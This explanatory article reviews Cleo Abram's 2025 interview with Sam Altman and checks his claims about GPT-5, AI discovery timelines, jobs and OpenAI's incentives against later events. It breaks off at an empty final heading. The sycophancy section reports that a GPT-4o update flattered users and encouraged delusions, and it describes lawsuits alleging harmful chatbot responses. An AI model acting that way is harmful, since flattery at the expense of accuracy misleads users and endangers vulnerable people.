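# Cleo Abram's 2025 interview with Sam Altman: what was claimed, what was left out and how it was judged

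## How the interview came about and what it set out to do

In August 2025 the American video journalist Cleo Abram published an interview of a little over an hour with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The video, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5... And What's Next*, came out alongside GPT-5, OpenAI's new AI model. Writers at the time picked out Altman's remarks that a child born today will never be smarter than AI, and that if he were 22 and leaving college he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history". *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025), published in the magazine Fortune within days, was built around the second remark. The interview is still worth citing mainly because Altman also named a year by which he expected AI to make a significant scientific discovery and described what would count as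 superintelligence, and a reader in late 2026 can check some of this against events.

### The interviewer and her show

Abram made technology videos for the news site Vox until 2022, when she left to start her own YouTube channel. Its main series, Huge If True, explains new science and technology to a general audience in an openly hopeful tone. The channel had nearly six million subscribers in June 2025, according to Semafor's media podcast *Mixed Signals* (2025). A year later it had more than eight million. Semafor billed her as a "professional optimist" and interviewed her about why she had started an optimistic show in a pessimistic time and how she handles conversations with people like Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Altman interview is part of her long-form series, Huge Conversations.

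Abram explains her optimistic approach in the first minute with Altman. She tells him the show covers how science and technology could make the future better because "if people see those better futures, they can then help build them". She therefore wants guests to describe a future in enough detail for viewers to want it and work towards it. Near the end of the hour, she says she usually asks for a general future and then presses for specifics. She starts from the desirable future, but she also asks Altman who gets hurt if everything goes as he hopes.

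### Altman, OpenAI and GPT-5

Altman worked in start-ups before he turned to AI. According to Towey's *Is Sam Altman Playing Us?*, a profile for the newsletter RocaNews, he dropped out of Stanford, sold the social networking company Loopt for $43.4 million in 2012, and went on to run Y Combinator, the investment programme that helped launch Airbnb and Reddit. He then turned to OpenAI, which he had co-founded as a nonprofit. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but he was trying to build it by the time Abram interviewed him.

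GPT-5 is a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word. Altman tells Abram that many experts mocked the idea of GPT-1, OpenAI's first such model, and that the models got predictably better as the company added data and computing power. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones during training, to produce "reasoning" models that work through a problem before they answer. GPT-5 combined the two lines of work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), it consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. It was also a general-purpose model, unlike AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins.

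At launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT for both free and paying users. VentureBeat put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million.

Three other terms used in the conversation need defining. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that outdoes people at nearly everything. Abram's filmed introduction describes systems that could "far exceed humans in almost every field", and Altman later offers a more concrete test. "Alignment", among people who work on AI safety, means making a system's aims match what people intend, but Altman uses "aligned" more loosely, for a product that serves its user's goals. "Sycophancy" is a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy or their welfare. It was a sensitive subject for OpenAI, which earlier in 2025 had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, the previous default model, for making it "excessively flattering or agreeable".

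### When they recorded it, and what the transcripts get wrong

Abram and Altman almost certainly spoke on Wednesday 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI announced GPT-5. Neither gives the date, but while discussing improvements in algorithms, Altman mentions an open model that OpenAI had released "just yesterday". *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of two models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone could download, is dated 5 August 2025. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, also reported that the release happened that Tuesday.

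Apart from the opening, the tenses also indicate that the interview was recorded before GPT-5 launched. In her first question, Abram says OpenAI has "just launched" GPT-5, which was true when viewers watched the interview but not when she spoke. Later, Altman predicts that GPT-5 "is going to launch" and that OpenAI won't be able to meet the demand. Abram says she has had the model for only a couple of hours and is still learning how to use it. Her impressions of GPT-5 are therefore limited, and nearly everything in the interview about the model's quality comes from Altman, who heads the company selling it.

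The release date is less certain. The transcript site The Singju Post (2025) dates its page 8 August, so the video was out by then. Abram is unlikely to have published a conversation about a product before its launch on the 7th. That leaves the 7th or the 8th, and the 7th is somewhat likelier because the site may well have dated the page by when it posted it.

Two written versions of the interview garble Altman's sentence about OpenAI's open model, so their wording can't be fully trusted. In The Singju Post's text, Altman has released "GPT-4o mini Open Source models" that are as smart as "O1 mini". In Versolexis's condensed, machine-made transcript, the model is "GPTOS" and the comparison is with GPT-4o Mini. The model's real name was gpt-oss, and OpenAI's announcement compares the larger of its two versions with o4-mini, which is very probably what Altman said. He adds that the model runs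 on a laptop. OpenAI's own description is more modest, since the version that came close to o4-mini needed a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the one that ran in 16 gigabytes performed more like the older o3-mini.

A garbled product name does little damage, but other slips change who said what, or what they meant:

- Versolexis gives Altman a remark about having a job nobody would have imagined a decade ago. In The Singju Post's version it is Abram's, part of her question about future work, and it suits a YouTuber better.
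- Asked when AI will make a major discovery, Altman first names early 2025, which was already past, then says "sorry" and moves to 2026. Versolexis keeps the wrong year and drops the apology.
- Altman describes users who missed the old, flattering ChatGPT, and who told OpenAI it had been great for their own mental health even if it was bad for other people's. Versolexis shortens this until it reads as Altman's own verdict.

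Human writers have also quoted Altman inexactly. Towey puts "No child born today will be smarter than AI" in quotation marks, but both transcripts have "a kid born today will never be smarter than AI". The Singju Post's transcript is fuller and a better guide to the argument, though it lacks the filmed introduction, which Versolexis includes. The video is the best source for Altman's exact words.

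### Time travel, with three subjects ruled out

Before her first question, Abram told Altman she would leave out "valuation or AI talent wars or fundraising". The talent wars are the contest among AI companies to hire one another's researchers. She said other people had covered all these subjects very well, and Altman agreed. The subjects were still current. On the day GPT-5 launched, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* that OpenAI, valued at $300 billion, was in talks that would value it at $500 billion.

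In their place, Abram proposed to "time travel" with Altman to moments in the future he was trying to build. The first is in 2030, when they are teenagers scrolling through videos and wondering which are real. Her example is a clip of rabbits bouncing on a trampoline, which had fooled many people that summer. Altman mentions cryptographic signatures, which could prove where a video came from, but he expects people's idea of "real" to loosen gradually instead, as it already has with phone cameras that quietly improve every picture. The second moment is in 2035, when they are graduating from college.

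The imagined trips to future years start to become hard to sustain here. Altman suggests that a graduate might leave to explore the solar system, then says ten years is too far off to imagine if change continues at its current rate. Abram brings the question back to 2030. She moves a stop planned for 2040, about medicine, to 2035. She had planned another in 2050, to ask what a change "10 times bigger and 10 times faster" than the Industrial Revolution would feel like, and remarks that all her timelines are getting shorter. The passages built on these trips take up about thirteen minutes altogether, according to the chapter times in BriefRead's summary of the video, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5... And What's Next*. Most of the hour is a fairly ordinary interview about what GPT-5 can do, how OpenAI builds its models, what the company has got wrong and why some people who work on AI expect it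 to kill everyone. Abram says she hadn't planned to ask that last question.

She had also collected questions from other executives and read two out word for word. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, asked when a large language model would make a significant scientific discovery, and Altman answered with the most checkable prediction of the hour. Huang wrote that facts are objective but truth is personal and depends on culture and belief, and asked how one AI could know the truth for everyone in every country.

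Altman said he wasn't sure he agreed with those definitions, but accepted them to save time and answered a narrower question about personalisation. He expects everyone to use the same underlying model, with added context that makes it behave as a person or community wants. As evidence, he cited ChatGPT's memory feature and a friend's ChatGPT, which had taken personality tests on the friend's behalf and matched his scores. These examples bear on whether a model can pick up someone's outlook, but they don't address the harder part of Huang's question, which is what the model should tell two people whose outlooks conflict.

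### One appearance among many

Altman was a frequent podcast guest. Towey, using figures from the podcast database Podchaser, counted more than 40 appearances in three years on at least 28 podcasts, including Joe Rogan's and Bill Gates's, and OpenAI had recently started its own podcast. In late July Altman had spent an hour and a half with the comedian Theo Von. *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (Harvey, 2025) quotes him telling Von, "My kid will never ever be smarter than an AI." He repeated the thought in August in the best-known line of the Abram interview, so at least some of what sounds spontaneous there was well practised. Abram had watched the Von interview and took one of her questions from it.

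Altman's hosts wanted different things from him. Smith (2025) wrote up a conversation with the journalist Emily Chang later in August. In September Altman spoke with the commentator Tucker Carlson. According to Roytburg (2025), in *I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched*, Carlson wanted an "angst-filled" Altman who would admit that his power tormented him. Altman could be gloomy elsewhere too. Lichtenberg notes that he had recently warned, at a Federal Reserve event in Washington, of a coming "fraud crisis" from software that imitates voices.

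Towey wonders whether the aim of all this was to improve the public's opinion of AI, though he says he can't know. He cites a Pew survey in which only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next 20 years. There is firmer evidence that OpenAI put effort into promoting the GPT-5 launch in particular. It invited five developers to its offices a couple of weeks beforehand. One of them, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), describes signing a confidentiality agreement and a video release, then being paid for his time as he tried the model in front of a professional film crew. In the week of the launch, OpenAI also offered reporters an on-the-record dinner with Altman. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, a column from the following week, covers the backlash against GPT-5 and the talk of an AI bubble. Abram used GPT-5 for a couple of hours before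 its release, which suggests that the company cooperated with her too, but she mentions no terms, and neither she nor Altman says who proposed the interview.

Altman has continued to give interviews. In October 2026 he discussed mathematics, swarms of AI agents and the price of compute over beer with John Collison, Patrick's brother and co-founder at Stripe, in the video *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026).

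## What Altman said about AI progress, discovery and superintelligence

### GPT-5, from Snake to "every field"

To show what GPT-5 could do, Altman recalled that as a schoolboy he had spent a long time writing Snake for a TI-83, a graphing calculator that was miserable to program. He asked an early copy of GPT-5 for a game in the same style, and he said it "did that perfectly in seven seconds". He then typed in one new idea after another and watched the game change. He thought that getting software made to order almost instantly would help define the GPT-5 era.

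That claim has held up. A week after the launch, Platformer judged GPT-5 clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing, often faster, and apparently less prone to invent facts. By October 2026, Altman was telling John Collison on Cheeky Pint about children of eight or ten who make full 3D games in ten minutes. Snake alone would have been weak evidence, since models can learn from the many versions programmers have already written.

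Late in the hour, Abram said AI still felt as if it were in its first inning. Altman objected that viewers had GPT-5 on their phones and "it's smarter than experts in every field". OpenAI's own scientists were more careful in an account of how researchers had used GPT-5. They warned that the model can invent plausible citations, mechanisms or proofs, that it sometimes misses the subtleties of a field, and that "expert oversight remains essential". Altman's claim isn't true in any ordinary sense if experts have to check the model's work.

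Altman gave a better account of GPT-5 near the start of the interview. After Abram listed GPT-4's exam results, which beat 90% of people on several admissions tests, he replied that a system can do all that and still "clearly does not replicate a lot of what humans are good at doing". He said anyone who heard those scores on the day GPT-4 came out would have predicted large effects on jobs, and large benefits too, that had not yet arrived. He expected the same to happen with GPT-5, and he praised it only for tasks that might take an expert between three minutes and an hour. The launch tended to support his view, since users objected strongly, partly to the removal of GPT-4o, even though the new model was better by most measures.

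### Collison's question and the bet on late 2027

In a written question, Patrick Collison asked, "What comes after GPT-5?" He also asked, "In which year do you think a large language model will make a significant ..." and "what's missing such that it hasn't happened yet". Abram paraphrased his two exclusions, which were mathematics and specialised models like AlphaFold.

Altman replied that it depended on what counts as significant. Some people might accept a discovery in early 2026 and others not until late 2027, but he bet that by late 2027 most would recognise at least one significant "AI-driven" discovery. This is a little easier to satisfy than what Collison asked, because a discovery can be "AI-driven" even if people did much of the work, and the phrase would also cover a specialised model. Altman's prediction also depends on general agreement, which is hard to measure and could come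 later than the discovery itself.

Altman said AI still lacked the necessary "cognitive power", which he measured by task length, the time a skilled person would need for the same job. A year earlier, OpenAI's models could do school competition problems that take a professional mathematician between a few seconds and a few minutes. In summer 2025, one of them reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students, which sets six problems over nine hours, or 90 minutes each. A significant new theorem might take one of the world's best mathematicians 1,000 hours. He thought OpenAI could reach that level if it kept scaling up its models.

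Altman gave no rate of progress, but his figures imply one. If the older problems took three minutes, the move to 90 minutes was a 30-fold increase in about a year. Going from 90 minutes to 1,000 hours is a further increase of about 670-fold. Two more 30-fold steps would multiply the time by 900, so the same pace would reach 1,000 hours in roughly two more years. That points to summer 2027, a few months before the deadline in his bet. The estimate changes by less than a year if the older problems took 30 seconds, which leaves about one and a quarter years to go, or five minutes, which leaves about two and a quarter.

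The pace is the shakier assumption. A 30-fold rise in a year means task length doubles every two and a half months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the doubling time for programming tasks at four to four and a half months, based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A 670-fold rise takes a little over nine doublings, so at the programming pace AI would reach the 1,000-hour theorem between autumn 2028 and early 2029.

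OpenAI's official forecast was closer to that slower schedule. Three months after the interview, its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in "2028 and beyond". The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because the company was describing what it felt "pretty confident" about and Altman was saying what he would bet on. But someone who had heard only the interview would have thought OpenAI expected major discoveries sooner than its published forecast did.

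Measuring tasks in hours is also a problem in itself. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would correspond to replacing human programmers, or whether any finite length would. The same doubt applies to Altman's theorem, because nobody knows how long an unproved theorem will take to prove. A mathematician who gets nowhere in 90 minutes may need a new idea rather than the other 998 hours. All of Altman's evidence also came from mathematics, the one subject Collison had asked him to leave out, and Abram did not challenge him on this.

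### What AI had discovered by December 2026

By the end of August 2026, a year after the interview, OpenAI was listing new results on old problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including advances in geometry, cryptography and complexity. According to the summary of Altman's October interview on Cheeky Pint, OpenAI's internal experiments also proved hard problems "like Navier-Stokes", the equations that describe how fluids flow. By Altman's own standard, his forecast looked good more than a year before it was due, and OpenAI's prediction of "very small discoveries" in 2026 already looked too cautious.

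The bet is harder to settle by Collison's standard, which excludes mathematics. OpenAI's account of GPT-5 in research includes new scientific results obtained with AI, but it presents its cases as hand-picked illustrations, not a systematic sample. In January OpenAI (2026) quoted Kevin Weil, its vice-president for science, as saying that more researchers were using AI on open problems and in experimental work, and that results were "starting to show up across fields". He also said, "We're still early".

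Help of this kind can be valuable without being a significant discovery that most people credit to AI. Altman's answer to that half of the question still has a year to come true.

Abram asked Altman what she would be interviewing him about in a year. He suggested it might be how the world should think about "GPT-6 discovering new science", but added that OpenAI might not deliver that. He was a little bolder in October 2025, when he told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-5's contributions to science were "very tiny things" and saw a chance that GPT-6 would "really do it" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, judging by the date of *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026). That was thirteen months after Abram's interview, so Altman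 was close on timing. When John Collison interviewed him in October 2026, they did spend about seven minutes on AI discoveries, under the heading of mathematics.

### Why science outside mathematics is slower

Altman gave a good explanation for this gap when answering a different question. Abram asked him to imagine an AI in 1899 that had all of physics up to that point and nothing later, and to say when it would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He applied the question to the future, asking whether a superintelligence could finish high-energy physics by thinking very hard about existing data or would need a new particle accelerator. He didn't know, but suspected that most big advances would need new instruments and experiments, because "the real world is slow and messy".

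This leaves Abram's well-chosen example unanswered. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, and one of its first successes was to explain a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. If pure thought could have produced any great theory in 1899, it may have been that one. Altman's guess seems right for most of science, though, and it weakens his own argument from task length. A model that can reason for 1,000 hours may be able to finish a mathematical proof, which needs no laboratory, but biological research would still have to wait for cells to grow.

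He pictured the cure for a cancer in this way. In his scenario, GPT-8, a model that does not yet exist, reads everything it can find and asks a lab technician to run nine experiments. Two months later the technician sends back the results. GPT-8 thinks again, requests one more experiment, proposes a molecule, and moves on to studies in mice and then in people, before explaining how to get the drug past the American regulator. This is the interview's most concrete picture of the future. Altman presented it as a wish and gave no date for it, though he separately hoped that by 2035 AI would help to cure or at least treat a significant number of diseases. In his account, nearly all the waiting is for experiments and trials rather than for the model. Trials in people take years, and he offered no reason to expect AI to shorten them.

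In 2026 Altman said on Cheeky Pint that his field had not explained well why the benefits of AI were worth the risks. He imitated a listener sceptical of such promises: fine, the model will cure cancer "someday", and maybe it will.

Abram also asked what limits progress in building the models. She named compute (the computing power to train and run them), data and algorithms. Altman added the choice of products, since research that never reaches people does little good. His main worry about compute was energy, because a gigawatt of electricity is very hard to find at short notice. He expected many more large gains from algorithms, though he admitted that OpenAI took a wrong turn with GPT-4.5 by making it too big while its new reasoning models were giving better returns.

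Altman's answer about data is the most relevant to Collison's question. He said GPT-5 already understood physics textbooks pretty well, so models now had to learn things that no dataset contains. Abram then asked how you teach a model to discover something, which was in effect the third part of Collison's question. Altman gave little detail. He said people form hypotheses, test them and update, "so probably the same kind of way".

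### Superintelligence at OpenAI

Altman defines superintelligence by two things a system could do at his own company. It would do better AI research than OpenAI's entire research team, so the best use of the company's processors would be to let the system decide which experiments to run. The same system would also run OpenAI better than he does. This definition is unusually practical because a company could tell from its own decisions whether it had built such a system, but outsiders would have to take its word for it.

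No AI runs OpenAI, but Altman returned to the idea in October 2025, telling Cowen it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. He expected AI to run most of a sizeable division within a few years, and thought people might take much longer to trust such a system than to build it.

Much more evidence is available on AI research. On a livestream later that October, Altman set targets of an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, declared the first target met. The company uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher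 a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every day that people worked.

The same report shows how far this is from Altman's definition. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, whereas his superintelligence would choose the experiments itself. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. Over the previous six months, people had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. On 18 November, OpenAI published another report, on where its agents remain uneven. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI concluded that humans are "still central".

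According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. That definition is broad enough to include a useful coding assistant, and the October measurements deserve more weight than a remark in an interview.

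The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. METR studied the company from the inside and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra, who worked from the public version, noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

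The forecasters at the AI Futures Project brought their dates forward because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company will have reached that point when it would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is close to the research half of Altman's definition. If they are right, it will happen before March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its first "legitimate AI researcher".

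## What Altman said about jobs, safety and OpenAI's incentives

### The 22-year-old and the 62-year-old

Abram told Altman that some leaders in AI expected it to replace half of the entry-level white-collar workforce within five years. She named nobody, but the forecast is from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He gave the news site Axios a range of one to five years in May 2025 and warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20%. Abram repeated the forecast more carefully than Fortune (2025), which left out "entry-level" and reported that Amodei predicted the end of half of all white-collar jobs.

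Altman agreed that "some classes of jobs will totally go away". He said this always happens and that young people adapt best, so he worried less about the 22-year-old than about the 62-year-old who doesn't want to retrain. He then made his "luckiest kid" remark, and when Abram asked why, he gave only reasons to do with creating something new. He said a graduate now has tools that can do what used to take teams of hundreds, and he thought it was "probably possible" for one person to start a company worth more than a billion dollars. He said little about graduates who look for a job instead, as most do.

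Later that month, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported on records from the largest American payroll software provider. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, even after the economists allowed for shocks that hit whole firms. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which extends the data to June 2026, still finds no sign of job losses across the whole economy. But the gap for young workers has grown to 19%, up from 15% in July 2025 by the same measure.

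Since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed staff, which doesn't affect a 62-year-old who already has a job. This evidence suggests Altman was worrying about the wrong age group, though he may still be right about who suffers more from losing a job, which these figures don't measure.

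The figures are also well short of Amodei's forecast. The gap grew by four percentage points in eleven months. At that pace it would reach about 36% in May 2030, when his five-year forecast period ends, though assuming a constant pace will be a poor guide if AI keeps improving as fast as it has. Roughly half of the present gap comes from growth in other occupations, not from lost jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and young workers have fared worse mainly where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

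Altman's claim about a one-person billion-dollar company is harder to check, because he said only that one was probably possible. TechCrunch had reported a smaller case that June, when Maor Shlomo sold Base44, a six-month-old tool for making apps from plain-language descriptions, to the website company Wix for $80 million. Shlomo was the sole owner, but by then he had eight employees. Altman was no less hopeful in September 2026, when he called it the best time in the world to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* points out that four days earlier he had told the same reporter how "sobering" the next AI models would be.

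### Who gets hurt if all goes well

Abram also raised the Industrial Revolution, which brought modern medicine and mass production but was very hard on many people for about a century. She asked who would still get hurt in the meantime if AI goes the way Altman hopes. Altman named no group this time and said he didn't really know what the change would feel like. He said some jobs would vanish and others would appear, as had happened before, and that society had proved resilient.

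Abram pressed him on what governments could do in advance, since sanitation and labour protections had come only after earlier revolutions had caused problems. Altman cautioned that he was not an economist. He thought "something fundamental about the social contract may have to change", but said it might not, and capitalism might find everyone new work as usual. He thought people would probably have to decide how to share access to AI. His preferred answer was to make computing power so cheap and abundant that people run out of good ideas for using it. Otherwise, he could imagine "quite literal wars" over it.

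Altman had already suggested "universal basic compute" on the All-In podcast in 2024, under which everyone would get a share of a future model's capacity to use, resell or give away. But a person who can't find work could live off a share of the world's computing power only if it sold for a good price, and it won't if compute is so plentiful that nobody can think what to do with it. Abundant compute would make many things cheaper, but the 62-year-old would still need an income. Compute is also what OpenAI sells. By March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Altman was describing intelligence as a utility like water or electricity, which people pay for according to how much they use.

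OpenAI put forward a set of policy ideas for superintelligence in 2026. In Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, Altman says that "agenda" is too strong a word for them and that some will be bad.

His forecast of the pace of change has held up better. He told Abram that AI might improve very fast but that "society has a lot of inertia", and he expected a slower transition than some of his colleagues did. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that he had once misjudged this. After GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected much more disruption very quickly, but companies first had to change their software, budgets and compliance procedures, and he was glad of the delay, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Three months earlier he had called a jobs apocalypse unlikely, in the same week that Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah spoke of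 "a real possibility" that AI would displace labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Payroll data up to June 2026 fit Altman's view better for the economy as a whole, but give some support to Olah's concern in the case of young workers.

### Sycophancy, and the users who wanted it back

Abram asked Altman what mistake would change how he led OpenAI, and he named ChatGPT's sycophancy, calling it "the worst thing we've done in ChatGPT so far". He said most users found the flattery merely annoying, but it encouraged delusions in some people with fragile mental states. Sycophancy was on OpenAI's list of dangers, he said, but was "not the thing we were testing for the most". The company had spent more time on dangers like bioweapons.

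That was generous to OpenAI. The company released the update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy. It had started to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreement, and the new reward weakened an older one that had limited the flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its measurements looked good and the users in a small trial seemed to like it.

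Altman described being alarmed by the same kind of change. People were sending ChatGPT billions of messages a day, and a researcher had made him see that one person could alter how it talked to everyone by making a small tweak to its personality. He called this "an enormous amount of power for one individual". Earlier in the interview he had compared AI companies to the makers of transistors, whom nobody now credits with shaping society. The comparison looks weak because no transistor maker could change overnight how hundreds of millions of people received advice about their lives.

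The conversation with the researcher had turned to procedures, such as how to test a change and how to tell users about it. Altman addressed who should have the final say in September 2025, when Tucker Carlson pressed him on ChatGPT's moral rules. He said that OpenAI consults philosophers and ethicists but that he and the board decide, and that "the person you should hold accountable is me" (Fortune, 2025). By October, according to Conversations with Tyler, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover.

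OpenAI had made ChatGPT less sycophantic, and Altman told Abram it was heartbreaking that some users asked for the old personality back because nobody in their lives, not even a parent, had ever encouraged them. He thought OpenAI had gone about it badly but that some encouragement might be worth keeping.

The next day OpenAI launched GPT-5 and immediately cut off GPT-4o. Platformer called the user backlash the largest in the company's history. A week later, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with an upgrade and had not considered the relationships some people had formed with the older models. This is strange, because he had described such people with some feeling in the interview. He seems to have seen their attachment as a question about tone and not thought of it when deciding which models to remove.

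OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes one user who wrote of losing "my only friend overnight", though Altman put the share of users with unhealthy relationships to ChatGPT at "way under" 1%. OpenAI's later estimates support his percentage. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), published that October, reports that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment and a similar share showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so each share still amounted to about 1.2 million people. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice.

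In August 2025, within three weeks of the interview's release, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and Altman. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) notes in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* that their 16-year-old son had died by suicide that April after allegedly discussing methods with ChatGPT. The parents allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users psychologically dependent on it. OpenAI denied in court that it had caused his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

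Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. Two of these unproven allegations concern subjects Altman had raised with Abram. He had acknowledged the delusions, and had named health advice as one of the GPT-5 improvements OpenAI was proudest of.

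### "We haven't put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet"

Abram asked for a decision that had been best for the world but not for winning the race. Altman said there were many, and that ChatGPT tries to help you with your goals, not to keep you using it all day or "get you to buy something". He said OpenAI could do many things to "juice growth or revenue", and he was proud of how rarely they distracted the company. When Abram asked again for an example, he said OpenAI had not added a sexbot to ChatGPT. She said one would probably increase the time people spent in ChatGPT. "Apparently it does," he replied. A few weeks earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had added a flirtatious anime companion to its chatbot, Grok.

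At his dinner with reporters a week after the launch, Altman was firmer. He mocked companies that build "Japanese anime sex bots" and promised, "You will not see us do that", according to Roytburg. On 14 October 2025, he announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, under a principle of treating "adult users like adults". He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health and could now relax the restrictions because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Thirteen days later, the company published its estimates of how many users were suicidal or emotionally attached to ChatGPT.

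The announcement reversed a policy as old as ChatGPT and surprised OpenAI's press team, according to Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025). When critics objected, Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports him saying that the company would still forbid content that harms others and treat users in a mental-health crisis differently, but that freedom for adults was part of its mission. He had not strictly broken his word, since written erotica is not an avatar built to keep people talking. But he had told Abram that holding back in this area was an example of putting users first, and two months later he defended the opposite choice on the same grounds.

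OpenAI missed the December date, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely.

His remark about purchases became outdated sooner. On 29 September 2025, OpenAI announced a way to buy goods inside ChatGPT, with merchants paying a fee on each sale. In January 2026 it announced that it would test ads for American adults on the free and cheapest paid plans, and the ads began to appear in February. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers, that advertisers will not see conversations and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If OpenAI keeps those promises, Altman's claim that ChatGPT isn't trying to sell you anything may still be true of its answers. But the company's incentive has changed, because a company that sells ads earns more when people use its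 product more.

None of Altman's examples really answered Abram. OpenAI gives up little by declining to build a sexbot if it can build one later, and Altman even said "yet". A year later he had better examples, because they involved delays that put a company at a disadvantage in a race. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks in 2026 to strengthen its safeguards. Altman also told Vanity Fair that OpenAI had held back a model, Astra 6.1, that failed its safety standards, according to Zhao's (赵) Chinese summary of the interview, *Altman深度访谈*.

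### Fearing AI and building it

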